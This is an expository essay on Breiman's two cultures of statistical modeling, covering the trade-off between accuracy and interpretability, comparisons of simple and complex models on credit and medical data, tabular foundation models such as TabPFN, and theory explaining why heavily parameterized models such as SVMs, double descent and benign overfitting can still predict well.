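Breiman proposed combining many competing models instead of picking one. He cited a study by Arena and colleagues that used logistic regression to tell toxic chemicals from nontoxic ones. Each regression kept only four of 15 variables, and small changes in the data could change which four. Combining many such regressions, each fitted to a random redraw of the data, gave a more stable model that was significantly more accurate on a test set. Breiman called this "one possible fix" and said the problem needed serious attention.

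The example with four groups of 25 shows why averaging can work well. Each classifier is wrong about a different group, so the other three outvote it, and the majority is right about all 100 cases even though each classifier is only 75% accurate. Averaging also makes a decision about a loan or a prisoner depend less on one random seed, but it does not remove the influence of choices that all the models share, such as which data to use and what to predict.

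Averaging also fails when the data are consistent with very different answers. In the epidemic example, averaging the forecast peaks of 1.5% and 15% gives about 8%, which neither version of the model predicts. D'Amour likewise argues that averaging contradictory causal models rarely gives the right answer. In his team's experiments, averaging often improved results on stress tests, but when the copies varied a lot, the average could do worse than the best single copy. He recommends stating more precisely what a model has to do, testing for it, and using subject knowledge and better-designed data collection. For the epidemic, that would mean finding out how long patients stay infectious.

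## Accuracy and simplicity

Averaging many models makes predictions steadier, but nobody can follow a hundred models. Breiman saw this as part of a wider conflict between accuracy and simplicity, which he called the *Occam dilemma* after Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. He argued that accuracy generally requires complex methods, and that "simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors". If so, a hospital or court that insists on a readable model has to accept more mistakes.

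### Breiman's evidence

Breiman gave a single decision tree an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and a random forest an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. In the late 1970s, he had seen how readable a tree could be when he studied delays in criminal trials and explained a large tree to a group of Colorado judges. One branch showed that District N was slower than the others. Breiman did not comment on it, but as he left he heard one judge tell another that he had known "those guys in District N" were dragging their feet.

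For prediction, he compared the error rates of single trees and forests on ten data sets. Six of them show the range:

| Data set | Single tree | Random forest | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters of the alphabet | 12.4% | 3.4% | 73% |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% | 64% |
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% | 51% |
| Satellite images | 14.8% | 8.6% | 42% |
| Types of glass | 30.4% | 22.0% | 28% |
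| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% | 4% |

The letters, digits and satellite images came with separate test sets. For the smaller data sets, Breiman held out a random tenth of the cases, trained on the rest, and averaged the results of 100 such splits. The largest relative difference was on data from the space shuttle, where the tree made nine mistakes in 14,500 test cases and the forest made one. An earlier project had compared 18 methods on four of the larger data sets, and the forest came first on all four.

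The diabetes result is much weaker. A gain of 1.1 percentage points is about eight of the 768 people in the data, and each error rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Repeating the split 100 times does little to reduce this uncertainty, because every split uses the same 768 people.

The table also includes only one simple method, the trees built by Breiman's CART program. He compared a forest with logistic regression on data from only 155 hepatitis patients. The forest was wrong 12.3% of the time and the regression 17.4%.

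Breiman's advice was to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why". When Efron objected to black boxes, Breiman replied that science moves from simple models to complex ones, and that physicists accept general relativity although its equations are much harder than Newton's. The comparison is not very close, because general relativity is hard to solve but its central equation fits on one line and has almost no adjustable numbers. A random forest contains thousands of separate questions, all fitted to the data.

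### Hoadley's scorecard

Hoadley disagreed because his company sold models that were both accurate and readable. A credit scorecard cuts each characteristic of a customer into intervals and gives points for each interval. No late payments in the last six months might be worth 40 points, one late payment 25, and two or more 5. The customer's score is the total:

$$\text{score} = \sum_j w_j(x_j)$$

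where w_j(x_j) is the number of points for the customer's value of characteristic j. A client can read off why one customer scored lower than another.

The Fat Scorecard, with its 27 characteristics, had 162 of these point values, or weights. Hoadley fitted them by logistic regression, the standard data model, but ignored the textbook advice on how to use it. Only one of the 162 weights was statistically significant at the 5% level, so a conventional analyst would have thrown out most of the model. If every true weight had been zero, about eight would have passed that test by chance, on average.

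Yet the scorecard predicted very well. On the same data, a colleague had built a neural network with 2,000 connections, and the scorecard slightly outperformed it on the test sample. Hoadley was sure that he was missing interactions, where the effect of one characteristic depends on another, so he tried adjustments for various groups of customers, but none improved the results.

A score can be accurate even when its individual weights are too uncertain to interpret. Suppose a score uses both the number of late payments in the last six months and the number in the last seven. These numbers are nearly identical, so the data determine how many points they should contribute together but not how to divide those points between them. Each weight therefore has a very large margin of error, but dividing the points differently would hardly change the score.

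Hoadley turned his experience into a "Ping-Pong theorem". If Fair, Isaac gave Breiman its data and revealed how well its best model did, Breiman could build a forest that did better. But if Breiman then revealed his result, Fair, Isaac could build a scorecard that beat the forest, perhaps by adding characteristics and splitting the customers into more groups. The "theorem" is a boast, and the procedure it describes is likely to overfit the test set, since each side keeps working until it beats a known score. A fair comparison would test the final models on new cases.

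Breiman answered that developments in algorithmic modeling showed the Fair, Isaac method to be "an exception". He offered no results on credit data, but described a computer scientist who managed money with large neural networks. The scientist kept his clients happy by showing them trees fitted to the networks' inputs and outputs. Breiman wrote that in stock prediction and credit rating, accuracy comes first and interpretability can be "finessed".

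### Rudin's argument from noise

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks Hoadley's case is the norm, and her own experience was similar. From 2007 she worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York City, using repair tickets typed by dispatchers and cable records going back to the 1880s. Boosting and other complex methods did no better than logistic regression. In an interview with Scallan (2026), *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, she recalled that her first black box had recommended repairs that made no sense. When she switched to simple models, the power company's engineers could read them and point out errors in the data, and accuracy then rose well above that of the black boxes. Part of the gain came from better data, which would presumably have helped a black box too, but the engineers could not have found the errors by looking at one.

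Rudin's explanation for such results starts with noise, meaning randomness in the outcome among cases with the same inputs. For example, one of two borrowers with identical files may repay while the other loses a job and defaults. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample, so models chosen from a very flexible family do worse on new cases. The analyst responds by searching a simpler family, in which a larger share of the models are about equally good.

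The rest of the argument is geometric. If the set of good models is large enough to include some complicated function and everything within a certain distance of it, the set often includes a simpler function too. For example, a step function with four steps may run close to a wiggly curve of risk against age, in which case it is also a good model and is short enough to write on an index card.

A made-up example shows how noise brings models closer together. Without noise, a complex model would be right in 98% of cases and a simple one in 94%. Chance then reverses a share η of the outcomes. A model that would have been right in a share a of cases is now right in

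$$a' = \eta + (1-2\eta)\,a$$

With η = 0.3, the complex model is 69.2% accurate and the simple one 67.6%, so the gap has shrunk from 4 points to 1.6. The gap is also harder to detect. If the simple model makes all the complex model's mistakes plus some of its own, the gap reaches two standard errors at about 100 test cases without noise and about 620 with it. With enough data, the complex model still wins by 1.6 points, and a large bank might care about that.

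Rudin states two conditions. There must be enough noise to produce many good models, and simple functions must be able to approximate the complex ones well. The second condition is essential because having many good models does not guarantee that any of them is simple. In Efron's prostate study, forests that relied on entirely different genes were all very accurate, but the much simpler lasso predicted far worse. The study tried only one simple method on one small data set, so a better simple method may exist.

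She also thinks Breiman had too narrow an idea of simplicity. He compared complex methods with linear models and CART trees, but she also counts *generalized additive models* as simple. These add up a separate curve for each input, so the risk of reoffending can fall with age and then level off, whereas in a linear model it has to rise or fall at a constant rate. Hoadley's scorecard was an additive model with steps in place of smooth curves.

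Rudin argues that Breiman confused the trees CART finds with the best possible trees. CART picks one question at a time, whichever helps most then, and later prunes the result. Suppose a loan goes bad when exactly one of two conditions holds, and the four combinations are equally common. Half the loans are bad whatever the answer to either question alone, so CART has no reason to begin with either. Yet a tree that asks both questions is always right. Finding the best tree means searching an enormous number of combinations of questions, which was hopeless on a computer from 1984. Rudin reports that current programs can find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes, even on large data sets.

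This means Breiman's B for trees no longer applies to all trees. But it does not show that the best small tree would match a forest on his ten data sets, and Rudin's essay includes no such comparison. A small tree seems unlikely to match a forest at telling 26 letters apart.

Rudin accepts that complex models predict better on what she calls non-noisy problems, where the label is not random. A photo of a chair, for example, always contains a chair. She counts computer vision and language as non-noisy, and puts credit, medicine and crime among the noisy problems. Breiman's table roughly fits her division. The forest removed most of the errors on letters and digits and almost none on diabetes, though it also did well on glass, where error rates were high.

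Predicting the next word, as language models learn to do, is a very noisy task by her definition, because the same opening words can continue in many ways. Large networks still do far better at it than simple models, because they have a huge amount of text to learn from and the patterns in it are intricate. The amount of noise alone evidently does not determine how complex a model should be.

Eloyan and Rose (2021), in *Considerations Across Three Cultures*, proposed expanding Breiman's two cultures to three: parametric regressions, interpretable algorithms and complex algorithms. Hoadley and Rudin belong to the second, which Breiman did not treat as a separate culture, although his own CART helped to found it.

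### Two ways to read the same error rates

Five years after Breiman's paper, the London statistician David Hand argued that the gains from new methods were smaller than they looked. Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, took ten data sets at random and looked up the lowest error rate he could find in the literature for each. He compared it with linear discriminant analysis, a method from the 1930s that adds up weighted inputs and checks the total against a cutoff. Three of his data sets also appear in Breiman's table, so their results can go side by side:

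| Method | Diabetes | Breast cancer | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the commonest class | 35.0% | 34.5% | 75.8% |
| Linear discriminant (Hand) | 22.1% | 3.8% | 16.0% |
| Single tree (Breiman) | 25.3% | 5.9% | 14.8% |
| Random forest (Breiman) | 24.2% | 2.9% | 8.6% |
| Best published result (Hand) | 19.8% | 2.6% | 8.5% |

The researchers did not all test their methods in the same way, so small differences between their results mean little. The old linear method did at least as well as Breiman's random forest on the diabetes data, but made nearly twice as many errors on the satellite images.

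Hand measured how much of the possible improvement over guessing the linear method had achieved. If m₀ is the error rate from guessing, m_L the linear method's and m_T the best published one, this share is

$$\frac{m_0-m_L}{m_0-m_T}$$

It comes to 89% for satellite images and ranged from 85% to 100% across the ten data sets. Hand thinks this is typical, because inputs overlap and the first few steps of modeling pick up most of the information. If every input has a correlation τ with the response and ρ with every other input, a linear formula with d inputs leaves unexplained a share of the variation equal to

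$$V(d) = 1-\frac{d\,\tau^2}{1+(d-1)\rho}$$

With both correlations at 0.5, one input leaves 75% unexplained, two leave 67%, three leave 62.5%, and no number of inputs gets below 50%.

Friedman, Breiman's coauthor on CART, was not persuaded. In *Comment*, Friedman (2006) compared the error rates as ratios and found that in more than half of the ten examples the linear method made at least 45% more errors than the best one. He pointed out that if a program for reading zip codes makes twice as many errors, the post office pays twice as much to handle the misdirected mail. He also noted that models can differ in ways that error rates don't measure. If one model puts a borrower's risk of default at 10% and another puts it at 40%, both predict repayment, but a lender setting an interest rate needs to know which is right.

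Friedman has the stronger argument for zip codes, where the financial cost comes from mistakes. His ratios may be somewhat too high, as he acknowledged, because the best of many published results is probably partly due to luck. Hand (2006), in *Rejoinder*, agreed that the ratio might be the sensible measure there, but observed that borrowers change from year to year, while handwriting hardly does.

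Hand had tested this on personal loans from a large British bank. He trained a linear discriminant and a tree on every second customer among the first 5,000, then applied both to the customers in between and to every second customer after that, up to the 60,000th. The tree did better at first, but its advantage began to fade around the 40,000th customer. The loans ran for 24 months, and the bank could not be sure that a customer was good until the loan ended. By the time it had the full results for the first 5,000 customers and could start using the tree, it would have been dealing with roughly its 40,000th customer, about when the tree's advantage began to fade.

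This example involves only one bank and one tree. Hoadley's Fat Scorecard kept its lead over a thinner one for three years, so extra detail does not always go out of date. Friedman saw no reason to expect old methods to hold up better over time in general, since analysts who expect change can stop a modern method from following the training data too closely.

### Predicting illness and life outcomes

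Medicine offers a larger set of comparisons. *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) gathered 71 studies from 2016 and 2017 that used both logistic regression and a machine learning method, such as a forest or a neural network, to predict a yes-or-no outcome for patients. Most reported the *AUC*, which is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who had the outcome than to a random patient who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

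The studies contained 282 usable comparisons. The reviewers checked each one for five possible sources of bias, such as giving the two methods different predictors or tuning a model on its test data. In the 145 comparisons that passed every check, the average difference between the methods was zero. In the other 137, machine learning did better on average, by enough to raise an AUC of 0.75 to about 0.81. Kapoor and Narayanan later found the same pattern in predictions of civil war.

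If regression has an AUC of 0.75, the 95% interval for machine learning's average AUC in the fair comparisons runs from about 0.71 to 0.78, so a modest benefit remains possible. The review left out images and data with very large numbers of variables. The median study had 1,250 patients and 19 predictors, which is the kind of problem where Rudin would expect a tie. Only seven of the 71 studies had checked whether their regressions needed nonlinear terms, so some of the regressions could probably have done better.

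Ties in single studies are even weaker evidence. *Predictors of Six-Month Functional Outcome After Chronic Subdural Hematoma Surgery* (2026) compared methods on 78 patients who had surgery for bleeding around the brain. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.881, boosted trees 0.885 and a random forest 0.870. The researchers calculated that they could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.031, twice the largest they saw, and warned against treating the result as proof that the methods are equally good.

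*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik et al., 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest that social scientists ran on the same question. The 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for 15-year-olds and their families, such as school grades and eviction. They had 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age nine, and the organizers kept the test answers hidden. The best entries explained about 20% of the variation in grades and in material hardship, but only about 5% in the other four outcomes. They were only slightly more accurate than a simple regression with four predictors that an expert had chosen, and neither approach predicted well. Most of what determines these outcomes was either missing from the data or due to chance.

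### Networks trained on made-up tables

Rudin wrote in 2025 that huge neural networks had made no noticeable progress on many noisy problems "because they can't". Results on *tabular* data (rows of cases and columns of variables) now count against the claim that they can't. Boosted trees were for years the most accurate methods for such data. *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes an earlier version of the neural network TabPFN as the first model of its type to beat carefully tuned boosted trees on standard benchmarks.

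TabPFN works unlike any method in Breiman's paper. Its developers write a program that invents random mechanisms and uses them to generate an enormous number of artificial tables. They train the network to predict hidden outcomes in these tables. A user then gives it a real table with known outcomes, D, along with a new case x, and it returns a prediction without changing any of its weights. Ideally the result approximates

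$$p(y\mid x,D)=\sum_m p(y\mid x,m)\,p(m\mid D)$$

where m runs over all the mechanisms the program could have invented. Each mechanism's prediction counts in proportion to how plausible the real table makes that mechanism.

TabPFN's formula is a Bayesian average over assumed data models, and Breiman classed Bayesians as data modelers. But its users don't treat any of the invented mechanisms as a description of real borrowers or patients. They choose TabPFN for its accuracy, so it belongs with the algorithmic models. The developers' assumptions still matter, because the network learns what tables are like from the ones they invent.

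Prior Labs, the maker of TabPFN, reports in *TabPFN-3.5* (September 2026) that the latest version has 220 million parameters. It also reports that the strongest variant ranks first of 89 methods on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 data sets, and beat the best conventional model on 96% of the data splits. Results are similar in credit scoring, Hoadley's field. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 loan data sets. TabPFN-3 and a rival network of the same kind had the best average results, with the largest gains where there were few cases or few defaults.

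TabPFN exposes a gap in Rudin's argument. Noise in a small table limits how complex a model an analyst can fit to it. But TabPFN's weights were fixed beforehand, so they cannot fit the noise in the user's data, and the network uses information from outside the table. A simple model with the same accuracy may still exist, but an analyst would have to find it.

A model can also win often but by small margins. In *RAD-TFM* (2026), which reports scores on a scale where 1 is perfect, the gap between TabPFN and logistic regression varies by data set. On one set of heart data, TabPFN scored 0.935 and logistic regression 0.928. On distinguishing colon samples from uterus samples, logistic regression was slightly ahead, 0.967 to 0.962. On Madelon, an artificial data set where the answer depends on combinations of inputs, TabPFN scored 0.941 and logistic regression only 0.607. An additive model would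 have trouble with Madelon too, because it adds up a separate effect for each input.

TabPFN is not the most accurate method on every dataset. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) found TabPFN-3 slightly ahead of boosted trees on diabetes and heart disease, but behind on two large collections of intensive care records, scoring 0.792 against 0.819 on one and 0.759 against 0.792 on the other. Prior Labs reports that carefully tuned conventional neural networks are still better on very large tables, and on tests where the new cases come from a later period or from a group absent from the training data, such as a new hospital. On tests of this second kind, TabPFN-3.5 matches them for tables of up to 100,000 rows. Baesens and colleagues used cross-validation, which does not show whether their ranking would hold for next year's borrowers.

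### Where the trade-off holds

Breiman's dilemma holds for images, sound and text, and for some tables, such as his letters and satellite data, where the labels are nearly certain and the boundaries between classes are intricate. He was wrong to call Hoadley's result an exception for noisy data such as credit and routine medical records. On such data, a good scorecard or additive model often comes within a point or two of the best black box, and sometimes matches it. Whether the difference matters depends on the use. A bank with millions of loans may want the extra point, although a change in its customers could erase the gain.

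Whether a simple model can be accurate also depends on its inputs. Fair, Isaac turned 24 monthly bills and payments into characteristics such as the number of times a customer had recently been more than two months late. Much of the complexity was in that preparation, so the scorecard could stay simple. Breiman had done the same for the chlorine project. There is little noise in whether a compound contains chlorine, and raw mass spectra are hard to read, but his single tree did well because he had written a long list of sensible questions it could use. A forest might have done even better. Nobody knows how to write such a list for recognizing a chair in a photograph, so a network has to learn its own features from the pixels.

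## Why models with more parameters than data points can predict well

Breiman wrote the questions for his chlorine tree by hand, using what chemists knew. His third lesson from algorithmic modeling was that an analyst can also add thousands of inputs without knowing which ones matter. He named the lesson after the mathematician Richard Bellman, who coined "curse of dimensionality" for the trouble that comes with many variables.

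Textbooks advised analysts to avoid the curse of dimensionality by keeping only a few good predictors. As an example, Breiman quoted a 1983 article, coauthored by Efron, that called it unwise to fit 19 variables to 155 patients. Breiman thought dropping variables threw information away. He had run a random forest on 81 lymphoma samples, using all 4,682 measured genes, and its error rate was low.

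He also cited a program by Yali Amit and Donald Geman for reading the handwritten digits in NIST's collection. The program defined many thousands of small geometric features and averaged more than 1,000 shallow trees built from them. It misread 0.7% of 50,000 test digits, an error rate Breiman considered close to the limit of human readers.

### Support vector machines

Breiman's other example was the *support vector machine*, which grew out of Vladimir Vapnik's theoretical work. Suppose both very low and very high readings on a blood test mean illness. No single cutoff on the reading x separates the sick from the healthy, but if the analyst adds x² as a second feature, a straight line in the plane of x and x² can separate them.

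A support vector machine does this on a huge scale. The analyst adds products of the inputs, such as x₁x₂ or x₃²x₇, until a flat boundary can separate the two classes of training cases without error. The program then picks the separating boundary that is farthest from the nearest cases. Only these nearest cases, called the *support vectors*, determine where the boundary lies.

On the zip code digits in Breiman's table, separation took products of up to four pixels. Each image has 256 pixels, so the number of features is

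$$\binom{256+4}{4}-1 = 186{,}043{,}584$$

There were 7,291 training images, or one for every 25,000 features. The program never has to write the features out, because the size of its calculation depends on the number of training images, not features. It misread 4.1% of the test digits, compared with 6.2% for the random forest and 5.1% for a neural network designed for these data.

Breiman explained this success with a theorem of Vapnik's. If a separating boundary exists and there are N training cases, then, averaged over possible training sets,

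$$E[\text{generalization error}] \;\le\; \frac{E[\text{number of support vectors}]}{N-1}$$

The theorem is based on a test that leaves out each case in turn and rebuilds the boundary from the rest. If the omitted case was not a support vector, the boundary doesn't move and the case still falls on the correct side. Only support vectors can be misclassified in this test, so the error rate can't exceed their share of the cases. If the boundary for the 7,291 digits typically rested on 400 support vectors, the expected error would be at most about 5.5%.

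The number of features does not appear in the bound, but it matters indirectly. Breiman warned that more features mean more support vectors, and that a boundary with too many support vectors predicts badly.

### What Efron and Cox doubted

Efron wrote in his comment that statisticians had spent a century on estimates with little or no bias. Such estimates need many more cases than parameters, and he described good experimental design as a way to avoid "100 data points and 50 parameters". The new algorithms sometimes had more adjustable parameters than data points. He reasoned that their success must come from some form of biased estimation, unless the trade-off between bias and variance no longer applied. He thought the bias was obvious in methods that penalize large weights and harder to see in support vector machines, but "it has to be lurking somewhere inside the theory". He complained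 that statisticians had very little theory about heavily biased methods.

In support vector machines, the bias comes from choosing the boundary farthest from the nearest cases on either side. If the weights w are scaled so that those cases score +1 and −1, their distance from the boundary is 1/‖w‖, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Choosing the farthest boundary therefore means choosing the smallest weights that separate the classes with this scaling.

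Cox worried instead about logistic regression with many variables, which statisticians knew from experience often separates the training cases perfectly. They distrusted such results because perfect separation seemed unlikely to be real and the boundary was unstable. Cox suspected that cross-validation could give a "misleading illusion of stability" in such cases, though he accepted that only experience with each application could settle the matter.

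Cox was right that perfect separation is weak evidence. With 186 million features, the program could almost certainly have separated the 7,291 digits even if someone had labeled them at random. The evidence for Breiman's side was the 4.1% error on a separate test set.

Breiman told Efron that more theory was needed, and had titled one section of a recent paper "My kingdom for some good theory". He wanted theory about algorithms, including how accurately they predict and whether their calculations converge. Support vector machines were his best example of what such theory could produce.

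### Breiman's questions about neural networks

In a 1995 essay, "Reflections after refereeing papers for NIPS" (the main conference on neural networks), Breiman had already listed four questions that theory had yet to answer. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, quote them. The first was "Why don't heavily parameterized neural networks overfit the data?" He also asked what a network's effective number of parameters is, why training doesn't get stuck in a poor solution, and when to stop training.

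The number of parameters can be a poor guide to a model's flexibility, although many researchers at the time still advised against using more parameters than data points. For example, a formula that multiplies x by the sum of a thousand adjustable numbers has a thousand parameters, but it can only produce straight lines through the origin, just like a formula that multiplies x by a single adjustable number.

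In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and four colleagues published an experiment that ruled out the idea that large networks avoid overfitting because they are less flexible than they look. They republished it in 2021 as *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*. They took the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and replaced each label with one picked at random from the ten categories, so that a dog might be labeled an airplane. Then they trained standard image networks on these labels with the same settings they had used for the true ones.

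The networks learned every random label, and training took only a little longer than with the correct labels. They misclassified 90% of test images, the error rate expected from guessing among ten categories. On ImageNet, a network fitted 95.2% of 1.2 million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories. Networks could also fit images made of random pixels.

When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the training labels, the networks still fitted all the labels, and their test error rose steadily with the share of wrong ones. The networks had evidently learned the real pattern and memorized the wrong labels.

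This was bad news for the usual theory, which limited the gap between training error and test error by measuring how flexible a family of models is. One such measure, *Rademacher complexity*, assigns each of the n training cases a random label σᵢ, either +1 or −1, and measures how closely the best model f in the family can match the labels:

$$E_{\sigma}\left[\max_{f}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i f(x_i)\right]$$

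If the family can match any labels, this equals 1, its maximum, and the resulting bound guarantees only that the test error won't exceed 100%. Zhang and colleagues proved that even a small network can match any labels. For n cases described by d numbers each, a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters is enough. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 numbers per image, that is 103,072 parameters.

Engineers often restrict networks deliberately by penalizing large weights or training on altered copies of the images. These techniques improved accuracy on the real labels, but the networks still predicted well without them, so the restrictions did not explain the success either. Since the same network with the same settings could learn or memorize, the explanation had to involve the data and the solution that training found.

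### Double descent

In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019) found that test error can fall a second time as a model gets more parameters. In the textbook account, test error follows a U-shaped curve, falling at first because the model's bias shrinks and then rising because its variance grows. Belkin and colleagues trained a simple kind of network on 10,000 of the MNIST digits and gradually increased the number of random features it used. The test error followed the U up to 10,000 features, where the model could just fit the training data exactly but predicted no better than guessing. With more features, the error fell again, to below the lowest point of the U. They called this pattern *double descent*.

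Their explanation is that a larger family contains more ways to fit the data exactly, and some of these are smoother. In a small illustration, they fitted curves through ten points, using the smallest weights that fitted the points. With 40 features, the curve swung wildly between the points, and the scaled size of its weights was about 695. With 4,000 features, the curve was much smoother and the scaled size was about 159, because the larger family included fits with smaller weights.

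Belkin and colleagues found the same pattern in Breiman's favorite method. They let a tree grow until it fitted its training cases perfectly, then averaged more and more such trees. The error again rose and then fell. It fell because an average of many jagged trees is smoother than any one of them.

The peak can come when a model has more parameters than data points. A network that gives a separate score for each of ten digits has to match ten numbers per image, so with 4,000 images the peak came at about 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 units in the middle layer. By the same reasoning, an exact fit to ImageNet might take a billion parameters, more than many networks trained on it had. Belkin and colleagues thought the old U-shaped curve was the better guide in such cases. It may also be the better guide for large language models, since they usually have far fewer parameters than training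 tokens.

### Linear regression with more weights than cases

Double descent can occur without a neural network. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) derives it for linear regression, where we can calculate the error exactly. Suppose there are n = 100 cases, the p features are independent standard normal variables, and the noise has variance σ² = 1.

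With fewer than 100 features, least squares gives a single best set of weights. With more than 100, infinitely many sets fit every case exactly, and the analyst takes the one with the smallest sum of squares. Gradient descent, the method of small steps that engineers use to train neural networks, arrives at the same solution if it starts from zero. The average error due to variance is

$$\frac{p}{n-p-1}\,\sigma^2 \ \text{ for } p<n-1, \qquad \frac{n}{p-n-1}\,\sigma^2 \ \text{ for } p>n+1$$

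Hastie and colleagues give a simpler version for large samples, σ²p/(n−p) and σ²n/(p−n), which is slightly lower near the peak. Above 100 features there is also a squared bias of

$$\left(1-\frac{n}{p}\right)\lVert\beta\rVert^2$$

where β is the list of true weights. The table assumes that their squares add up to 4 in every row. It leaves out the noise in the new cases themselves, which would add 1 to each total.

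| Features | Variance | Squared bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | 0 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10.00 | 0 | 10.00 |
| 110 | 11.11 | 0.36 | 11.47 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 2.00 | 3.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 3.60 | 3.71 |

With close to 100 features, there is little or no choice of weights, and they have to take extreme values to match the noise. With many more features, the same prediction can be spread across many smaller weights. If one feature has a weight of 2, the square of that weight is 4. Four copies of the feature could give the same prediction with weights of 0.5 each, and the squares would add up to only 1.

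The predictions are still poor, despite the falling variance. The 100 cases give information about only 100 of the 1,000 directions, and the rule of smallest weights puts zero in the other 900, so on average it misses nine-tenths of the true formula. The total error of 3.71 is barely better than the 4.00 from predicting zero every time. In this example, the model with 50 parameters, the number that worried Efron, gives by far the best result in the table.

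Hastie and colleagues showed that the error depends on how the features relate to the quantity being predicted. If the features are all noisy measurements of a few underlying quantities, each new feature adds information about them, and the error can keep falling however many the analyst adds. This case is closer to Breiman's picture of thousands of features that each contain a little information. It is probably also a better description of photographs than assuming independent features, since neighboring pixels tend to be similar.

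### Fitting noise without much harm

In *Deep learning*, Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) review cases of *benign overfitting*, where a model fits noisy data exactly with little harm to its predictions. In these cases the fitted function is the sum of a simple part that predicts well and a "spiky" part that matches the noise at the training points but has little effect elsewhere.

A made-up regression shows how this can happen. It has 100 cases, one useful feature with variance 1 and a true weight of 1, and 10,000 junk features with variance 0.0001 each. The noise again has variance 1. The smallest weights that fit all 100 cases exactly give the useful feature about 99% of its correct weight and use the junk to match the noise. In a new case, the junk features take new random values, and their effects mostly cancel. They add a squared error of only about

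$$\frac{n\sigma^2}{m} = \frac{100}{10{,}000} = 0.01$$

where m is the number of junk features. Estimating the useful weight from noisy data adds another 0.01. So the formula fits its training data perfectly, noise included, and predicts almost as well as a regression on the useful feature alone.

Here the junk features act like a mild penalty on the useful feature's weight. If each junk feature also had variance 1, the penalty would be 10,000 times as strong, and the useful feature would get only about 1% of its correct weight. More generally, according to Bartlett and colleagues, good prediction with this kind of regression requires features that vary strongly in only a few directions, which are used for prediction, and weakly in a great many others, which absorb the noise.

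They conjecture that deep networks work similarly, but the proofs cover regressions and simplified two-layer networks. Much of the theory also treats a network as approximately linear in its weights, which is accurate only if training hardly changes the weights. None of the results they review shows a benefit from having many layers.

### A preference for simple functions

Small weights don't fully explain good prediction, even in linear models. Zhang and colleagues found that preprocessing some images gave a linear model larger weights but a lower test error. Mingard and colleagues proposed that neural networks tend to learn simple functions, meaning ones that a short description can specify.

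They tested this on a small problem. Each input is a string of seven yes-or-no values, so there are 128 possible inputs, and a function assigns yes or no to each. They trained a network on 64 of the inputs and tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training inputs perfectly, and one picked from these at random would, on average, be right on only half of the test inputs.

To see what a network prefers before training, they set its weights at random 100 million times and recorded which function resulted. They measured each function's complexity K by how well its list of 128 answers could be compressed. The probability of getting a particular function f fell off roughly as

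$$P(f)\;\propto\;2^{-K(f)}$$

The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, but the probability of each one falls at nearly the same rate, so the complex functions don't crowd out the simple ones.

Other researchers had already observed this preference, but they could not easily change it to see whether it mattered. Mingard and colleagues found they could weaken it by drawing the starting weights from a wider range. The altered network had the same number of parameters and still fitted its training data perfectly, but its predictions were much worse when the true function was simple. When the true function was very complex, both versions predicted badly. They saw a similar pattern in small experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

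This is probably the closest anyone has come to identifying Efron's hidden bias in a neural network. In linear regression, the third column of the table shows the bias directly. In the miniature networks, weakening the preference for simple functions made the predictions worse, as Efron's argument implies. The evidence for large networks is less direct, and Mingard and colleagues think that systems like GPT-4 depend on many preferences besides simplicity. They also say that the full question of why deep networks predict well is still open.

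Researchers disagree about where the preference comes from. Many have sought the explanation in gradient descent, which leads to small weights in linear models. Mingard and colleagues emphasize the network's structure more. They cite earlier work in which picking weights at random and keeping only those that fit the data produced nearly the same functions as ordinary training. The details of training can still change accuracy by several percentage points, which matters a lot in practice.

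Good prediction also requires suitable data. Mingard and colleagues cite an estimate that MNIST images vary in only about 15 important ways, although each has 784 pixels. They also point out that engineers can often delete more than 90% of a trained network's weights without making it less accurate, which partly answers Breiman's question about the effective number of parameters. These findings don't make the networks understandable to people, because a function that a compression program can describe briefly may still be impossible for a person to follow.

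### Old theory or new

Some statisticians would find a hidden preference unsurprising. *Reflections on Breiman's Two Cultures of Statistical Modeling* (2021) describes Breiman's research as work on large *regularized* models, which are constrained so that they don't follow the data too closely. It adds that Bayesian inference can be understood in the same way, without assuming that the fitted model is true, and that Breiman was wrong to dismiss it.

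The computer scientist Andrew Gordon Wilson went further in 2025, arguing that double descent and benign overfitting are not peculiar to neural networks and that long-standing theory already accounts for them. One of the results he relies on starts by giving every possible function f a probability P(f) before anyone sees the data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function satisfies

$$\text{generalization error} \;\le\; \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(f)}+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

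The number of parameters does not appear in the formula. If each function that takes K bits to describe gets probability 2^(−K), the bound depends on how far the trained network can be compressed. With 50,000 training images and δ = 5%, a network that compresses to 1,000 bits has a generalization error at most 8 percentage points above its training error. For a network that compresses to 10,000 bits, the limit is 26 points.

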